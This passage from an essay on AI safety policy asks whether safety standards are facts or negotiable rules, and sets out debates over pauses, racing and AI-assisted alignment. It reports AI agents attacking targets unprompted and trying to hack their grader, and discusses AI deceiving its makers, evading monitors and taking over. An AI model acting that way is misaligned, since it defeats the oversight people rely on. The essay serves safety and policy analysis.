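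Whether people's writing can change the requirement depends on how the requirement is stated. If S is a property of the finished system, such as having no wish to seize control, then a system without S is equally dangerous whether frightening stories in its training data or a programming error caused the flaw. The stories affect how likely developers are to achieve S and how much work it takes. But if the standard names a procedure, such as a certain amount of safety training, the amount that is enough for a model trained on one library may be too little for a model trained on another. People could change that requirement by publishing different books, so the argument fails for standards of this kind.

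Even then, the text matters regardless of what its author believes. A novelist who thinks AI is harmless can add a story about an evil robot to the training data, while a researcher who is terrified of AI but never writes anything adds nothing.

The effect of pretraining text could be larger for the systems people worry about most. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Hubinger has said that the problem may get far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because people have written much more negatively about those. Another participant in the discussion of Turner's post expected early text to matter for the first, barely superintelligent systems and its influence to fade after many rounds of self-improvement. Nobody has tested either guess. As the AI Futures Project points out, people who switch on a superintelligence while hoping that its pretraining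 text was positive enough have already failed.

### Using weaker AIs to meet the requirement

A requirement that is true of superintelligence can also do harm when people apply it to weaker AI. A ban on all advanced AI, for example, would include systems that might have helped researchers achieve S.

AI already does some of this research. One of the training sets that Kutasov and colleagues used consists of conversations in which a person asks for advice about an ethical problem. Claude wrote the problems, answered them, and then rewrote its answers to fit its constitution. Models trained on the full set misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% without the final rewriting. Turner's commenter has in mind a more ambitious use, getting a slightly superhuman AI to align a massively superhuman one.

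The proposal works if an AI can be good enough at alignment research while still too weak to fall under the requirement. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that such an AI is possible. To find out how a mind cleverer than any human might deceive its makers, the AI has to understand deception, oversight and the weak points of both, and it could use the same skills to deceive its own makers. Its best ideas would also be the hardest for people to check.

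Kutasov and colleagues ran into a mild version of this. Claude Opus 4 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 but more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove, so they wrote the advice with Sonnet 4, which was trustworthy enough.

The objection is strongest against an AI that solves the whole problem alone. People can check a rewritten conversation by reading it, and a tool that speeds up a hundred such jobs may help a great deal without ever producing an idea its users can't follow. A dangerous skill is also different from a dangerous goal. As Carlsmith argued, an AI of intermediate ability can be safe enough to use even if its motives would be disastrous in a system with unlimited power.

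Nobody knows exactly where K begins, and the abilities of one copy may be a poor guide to it. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. No one was hurt, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Plans for AI alignment research usually involve thousands of copies working together, so the group could fall under the requirement before any single copy does.

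A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a K system without S always brings catastrophe and that meeting S removes the danger. Somebody is going to build a K system eventually, and developers have a 10% chance of achieving S without AI help and a 50% chance with it. If they refuse the help, the risk is 90%. If there is a probability q that the assistant is itself a K system without S, using it brings a risk of

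q + (1 − q) × 0.5

which is lower than 90% as long as q is below 80%. Even an assistant with a one in five chance of being deadly would cut the risk from 90% to 60%. Those are terrible odds, but they beat the alternative. If people can postpone the K system instead, however, the alternative is to wait while the risk stays near zero, and then no such gamble looks attractive.

Lifland calls the companies' plans for AI-assisted safety research nebulous, and doesn't think that even with AI's help people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. On this view, the help could still be useful, but it needs much more time than the companies have allowed.

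A rule can also permit some uses of an AI and forbid others. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. As worded, the rule would still let the company use the new model for alignment work. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. But alignment and capabilities work overlap, since a better method of training a model to follow instructions also makes it a better product.

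The argument still holds in this case. Relaxing a rule for systems outside K doesn't give up anything that survival requires, and it may well lower the total risk. Someone who relaxes the rule because a system is probably outside K is relying on a factual judgment that could be wrong.

### "Somebody else will build it anyway"

A developer might believe that an AI without S would probably kill everyone, and build one anyway because it expects its rivals to. If both beliefs are true, the total risk was already at least h, and adding another system without S can't bring it below h. The developer has decided to accept the risk and has probably increased it.

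The "somebody else" in this reasoning includes people reasoning the same way. Suppose five developers decide independently, and each has a 44% chance of building. Each can correctly say there is a 90% chance that at least one of the other four will build, even though each is more likely than not to hold back. If three publicly dropped out, each of the remaining two would face only a 44% chance that the other would build. Expecting a race can help cause one, as the *Situational Awareness* example suggests.

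A developer who accepts a strong requirement should also find the race less tempting than a prisoner's dilemma suggests, because a developer gains nothing by being the first to build a machine that kills its builders. Such a developer would much rather hold back if rivals might do the same, and would be nearly indifferent if they certainly won't.

So the developer must have another reason for wanting to go ahead. It may want the money it would make before the disaster, or may doubt the requirement more than it admits. It may also hope to achieve S just in time, in which case it is still trying to meet the requirement but taking a large risk of failing. Amodei, who doesn't accept the strong claim, denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

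Fear of a hostile government is a more respectable motive. Amodei argues that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. A dictatorship that ruled the world through obedient AI would be horrific, but people would still be in control, so it isn't a catastrophe in the sense used here. Someone may accept a higher risk of extinction to prevent it, much as Compton was willing to do to keep the Nazis from getting the bomb first. They would be choosing which outcome is worse, and having a good reason for that choice doesn't lower the risk of extinction.

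People can influence whether others build. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Even if negotiations failed and research had to resume, Lifland would keep looking for ways to slow China, because his main aim is to prevent dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. Resuming research serves that aim only if the systems built along the way stay outside K, or if the time gained lets somebody achieve S.

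## Which reading each side of the AI debate assumes

Lifland's plan combines a claim about what safety requires with a set of rules for companies and governments. Several of the most prominent people in the AI debate don't fit the common picture of it, in which the cautious side treats alignment standards only as facts, as Coral does, and critics treat them only as rules that somebody could relax, as Amber does. Some people do fit that picture.

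### Two questions, four positions

We can sort people by whether they think S is necessary and whether they want a binding rule. The first answer depends on what S and the risk threshold h are. Here S is Lifland's condition that people know with high confidence how to build a superintelligence safely before anyone builds one, and h is 10%. Someone who thinks S is necessary therefore thinks that building a superintelligence without this knowledge carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

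Lifland accepts the claim and wants a rule, but others who accept the danger oppose a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) concedes a "moderate existential risk" but thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse. Wolajacy argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run and that investors scare easily, so a pause would probably end the boom and leave the field to advance only through slow improvements in computer chips.

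Amodei wants binding rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he thought President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory. But he believes careful developers can make the risk very small, and he doesn't ask everyone to wait until they reach the level of knowledge Lifland calls for.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) disagrees with people who regard any sufficiently powerful AI as an inherent danger to humanity's existence, and he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. He thinks a rogue AI would have to evade the other AIs monitoring it. Companies can reduce that risk, he argues, by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when something looks wrong, but only if they have a lead over competitors. He also calls it ridiculous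 to rely entirely on stopping AI through politics, though he might accept milder laws.

| | Wants a binding rule | Opposes one |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks S is necessary | Lifland: pause AI research and seek a treaty | wolajacy: take the risk, because a pause might never end |
| Thinks S is not necessary | Amodei: laws on testing and pace, but no halt | Decker: let careful companies keep their lead |

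Amodei's place in the table depends heavily on S. If S were only careful training, honest testing and a willingness to hold back a bad model, he would be in the same cell as Lifland. The place of wolajacy depends on h, because nobody would call a 95% risk moderate. With h that high, the top right cell would be nearly empty, because anyone in it would have to believe that no rule could work or that enforcing one would be worse than the catastrophe.

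### From a fact to a ban

Barak disagrees with much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he praises them for being open about their fears and the policies they want. He thinks it is tempting for people who expect extinction to hide that belief and push for regulation under a pretext.

The two parts still need separate arguments. Even if any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, an international ban might not work. Its supporters also have to show, for example, that countries could detect cheating and that enforcing the ban wouldn't start a war, which experiments on AI models can't establish.

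Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project illustrates the gap in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly shows whether deploying a particular model would directly cause harm. Even with the box, Westover wouldn't rely on a rule that blocked only the deployments it flagged as dangerous, because thieves could steal a model, or the methods for making it, before anyone deployed it. A company that promised to stop later would also find it harder to convince other countries than one that had already stopped.

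Nobody has the box, so many people propose that companies should make a "safety case", an argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. A company would have to convince outside auditors of this before deploying the model. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model powerful enough to be dangerous. Auditors under pressure to let progress continue would probably approve weak ones, and companies would continue their dangerous work with a "stamp of approval". Westover also worries that safety cases could hold companies back for too long, a complaint that makes sense only if the standard is a rule rather than a physical requirement.

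Westover prefers cruder limits for now, such as banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose another in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, checked by auditors. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They say this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so the 15% figure is not an estimate of what survival requires. They think governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

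Katja Grace, who in 2019 doubted that fragile human values made alignment so hard, now argues for stopping dangerous AI soon. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she judges the harm from regulating too much to be minuscule next to the harm from regulating too little. This is close to Rudner's reasoning about drugs and belt buckles. She could hold this view without thinking catastrophe likely, as long as she thought the chance was large enough to matter.

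In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Yet in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he defends a pause in which a leading company would stop its capabilities research, define the pause in its own terms, and move staff to alignment and products. If this didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training, even though the AI might be no safer than before.

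Officials and company leaders often combine a claim about survival and a rule for companies in one passage. Members of the New York State Assembly (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing is "likely the only" means of preventing a catastrophe, then asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. If pacing is the only protection, the pace matters a great deal, and the companies might negotiate one that suits them. The members did say they weren't offering the framework as a replacement for government action.

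*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no company has solved alignment "to a sufficient degree" to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has "shared safety bars". How well alignment works is a fact, but whether it works well enough depends on how much risk he would tolerate, and somebody would have to set the bars. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) similarly writes that the industry isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an "acceptable level", but he gives no figure for that level.

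One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* is clearer in a comment, writing that the problem is real, the remedy works only if countries act together, and a bad version of it could make things worse.

### Critics of the rule and critics of the fact

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith considers objections from people who accept that losing control of a superintelligence is a serious danger but still oppose holding AI back. He sets aside objections from people who deny the danger.

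Many critics don't address the danger. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, warned in testimony to Congress that "parochial, unneighborly" state laws could stall AI development and deprive Americans of its benefits. He may well be right about state laws, but avoiding them would not make a superintelligence any safer.

Others attack the motives of whoever proposes the rule. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Amodei's talk of slowing the frontier sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat", protecting Anthropic from competitors. This accusation is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should police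 itself, especially under the company that is currently winning. Karpf's case for regulation doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. Regulators have also shaped markets for technologies that nobody expected to end the world.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) shares the concern that AI is already moving too fast for institutions and may become too fast for its creators. But he disputes the rule that it should be halted, because halting it and resuming later from a worse position looks to him like a blunder. He prefers to adjust the speed, but complains that nobody knows what that would mean in practice.

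In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope disputes Yudkowsky's factual claim about survival. He argues that machine learning isn't much like computer security or rocket science, the fields Yudkowsky often compares it to. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, and can add or remove skills by doing arithmetic on its parameters. They can also double a model's size without other changes, whereas doing the same to a rocket's fuel tank would blow up the rocket. Pope also thinks that the AIs people are likely to build soon will resemble human minds more than Yudkowsky expects, because they learn mostly from human writing.

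Pope says that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating hostile AIs and "just thinks it's much harder than I do". If Pope is right about the difficulty, the case for a strict rule mostly disappears, regardless of how burdensome the rule would be.

Pope's engineering examples are good evidence that a model can become capable despite flaws in its training, but weaker evidence that its goals will stay good once it has power. His main advice for giving AIs good goals is not to reward them for bad actions. This works only if the grading is sound, and in the 2026 incident that worried Amodei, the agents tried to hack their grader. They were behaving rather like the clever opponent that Pope had argued is usually absent when a model is trained to have good values.

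Barak mainly objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that the book's view is too "binary". Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but nobody can see the top rung, which explodes and kills everyone. Barak replies that experience with AI so far doesn't look like that. He adds that the book describes nuclear reactors and spacecraft that failed but never mentions the ones that worked. Past successes are weaker evidence than they sound, because nothing goes wrong on the ladder until somebody reaches the top. Barak's better argument is that failures would grow visibly along the way.

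He grants that if AI systems were running much of the world's infrastructure and all of them suddenly turned malicious, the damage could quite possibly extend to extinction.

Barak asked what evidence would change his opponents' expectations. The commenter who wanted near-zero failures on safety tests answered partly with a condition for permission to continue, calling for companies to demonstrate such control "as a precondition of advancing the frontier". Someone could find such evidence encouraging without wanting the law to require it, or want the requirement while doubting that such tests prove much.

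Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also dispute the fact. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. All three founded Mechanize, whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent of it. If Barnett and colleagues are right about the evidence, the strong claim is unproven, but they need further arguments to show it's false.

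### "Very small" and "woefully inadequate"

Lifland and Mowshowitz both replied within two days to the essay of 30 November 2026 in which Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. They agree with him on a good deal. Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Mowshowitz agrees that a federal law should leave states free to go further, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Their main disagreements mix several kinds of statement:

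| Who | Statement | What kind it is |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The right choices can make the risks very small | Fact, with no figure for "very small" |
| Amodei | Pausing AI is infeasible | Fact about politics |
| Amodei | Pausing AI is undesirable | Judgement about which outcome is worse |
| Amodei | Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely | Rule for one company, which depends on its belief about a fact |
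| Mowshowitz | Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate" | Fact and tolerable risk together |
| Lifland | Getting the risk very small requires many years of slowdown | Fact |
| Lifland | The best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible | Rule |

Lifland's claim about many years is like von Wright's claim about heating the hut, because both concern what a goal requires. Lifland accepts Amodei's goal of a very small risk but disputes what it takes to get there. They could settle some of this disagreement with evidence. If alignment researchers made rapid progress in 2027 and their methods kept working on stronger models, Lifland should expect a shorter wait.

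Mowshowitz describes Amodei's position as the belief that "operational excellence" and moderate caution can reduce the risks to acceptable levels, which slightly changes the goal from "very small" risks. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how much risk a person tolerates as well as on its size. Somebody who tolerated a 20% risk could therefore share Mowshowitz's estimate of the danger and still find Anthropic's practices adequate. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but his objection is about superintelligence.

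Amodei's promise to stop is the strangest item in the table, because Anthropic otherwise argues that pausing alone could achieve nothing. He seems to accept that some dangers are great enough to justify stopping whatever competitors do. But he doesn't say how much risk he would consider safe or what evidence would change his mind, and Anthropic's written policy contains no commitment to delay when a careless competitor is close behind.

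Lifland could also share the belief on which Amodei's promise depends. He says people are more than a year or two from knowing how to build a superintelligence safely, but he doesn't say they never could. The promise would therefore not stop Anthropic even if Lifland were right about everything. But even if somebody could build the system safely one day, going ahead is justified only if the people building it can do so now.

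### Better than whom?

Amodei says Anthropic was founded on the idea that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. A company can meet this relative standard even if the absolute risk is enormous.

Suppose three companies each build a superintelligence and their failures are independent. The most careful company's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the other two carry 40% each. The total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 71%. If Amodei's "Race to the Top" works perfectly and the other two copy everything the careful company does, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The careful company has done a great deal of good, but the chance of catastrophe is still nearly even. Mowshowitz could accept all of this and still consider the most careful company's standard inadequate.

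A relative standard can also determine when a company releases a system. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes the idea that worried companies should stop on their own, and wants to leave room for what he calls "plan C". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies race ahead, build a very dangerous AI as early as possible, and then work on its safety until the last moment before a careless company would beat them. The AI gets two years of safety work if the careless company is two years behind, but only two months if it is two months behind, and the plan gives no reason to think that either is enough. Buterin says the plan is equivalent to openly nationalistic plans to win the race, because in both cases the people racing assume they are the good guys.

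The New York letter calls for the companies to work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the pace of the race for capability. Safety could be improving faster than capability and still be far behind. If capability stands at 100 and gains 10 points a year, while safety stands at 20 and gains 12, safety would need 40 years to catch up.

Some comparisons do concern what survival requires. Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that the harm an unaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to the aligned ones. The ratio between them is a candidate for S, and it could be wrong, for instance if attackers turned out to need far less computing power than defenders. Barak also uses an absolute standard, which even the company with the most reliable AI may not meet. He counts reliability in "nines", so that 99.9% is three nines, and wants developers to be able to reach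 as many as a high-stakes use demands, which he says nobody knows how to do yet.

A company that can't control its competitors has good reason to ask whether things would be worse if it didn't build. But it can't learn from the answer how dangerous its own system is.

### One quarrel as three questions

Amodei and Mowshowitz could argue indefinitely about whether Anthropic is careful enough. They would get further by answering three questions separately:

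1. How likely is catastrophe if somebody builds this system as it is?
2. How much risk is tolerable?
3. What happens if nobody builds it, or if this company doesn't?

The words "as it is" matter because Amodei's "very small" describes AI built after people have made the right choices, which in his view include slowing down. He might give a much worse figure for a far more powerful model built next year at full speed. Mowshowitz would have to say whether he is judging Anthropic's present practices or the best ones it could adopt with more time. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises a podcast episode in which Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe could still be below 50%, because people might combine approaches, and Christiano hopes that AIs will find a better one.

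Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz gives a number for tolerable risk. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can be much more than 90% confident that racing to build superintelligence will turn out well, so the plan has a double-digit chance of bringing the world to ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the charge that he was putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket. He thought it fitted the book's own proposal better, and said he favoured trying many measures at once. The discussion had moved from whether a 10% chance of ruin is too much to what the alternatives were, which shows how hard it is to stay on the question of tolerable risk.

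Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if AI development paused. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build AI first and that people would miss out on its benefits. He wrote in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Grace rejects wolajacy's prediction that a pause would become permanent, comparing people who fear this to a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists other ways a pause might backfire: companies might work in secret, countries might cheat on a treaty, or unused chips might pile up and make later progress more explosive. Irving's conditional pause would at least provide some evidence, because the company would see whether anyone followed.

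Suppose Amodei and Mowshowitz agreed that the total risk would be 10% if Anthropic built the system now. If Anthropic held back and a careless rival built one, the risk would be 20%. If holding back led to a treaty that lasted until people knew how to build safely, the risk would be 1%. Anthropic should then hold back if the chance of getting the treaty is above about 53%, since

0.01q + 0.2(1 − q) < 0.1

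when q, the chance of the treaty, is above that figure. They would now be arguing about diplomacy, and Amodei couldn't win by describing Anthropic's safety practices. A tolerable risk of one in a million wouldn't settle it either, because both options are far above that limit.
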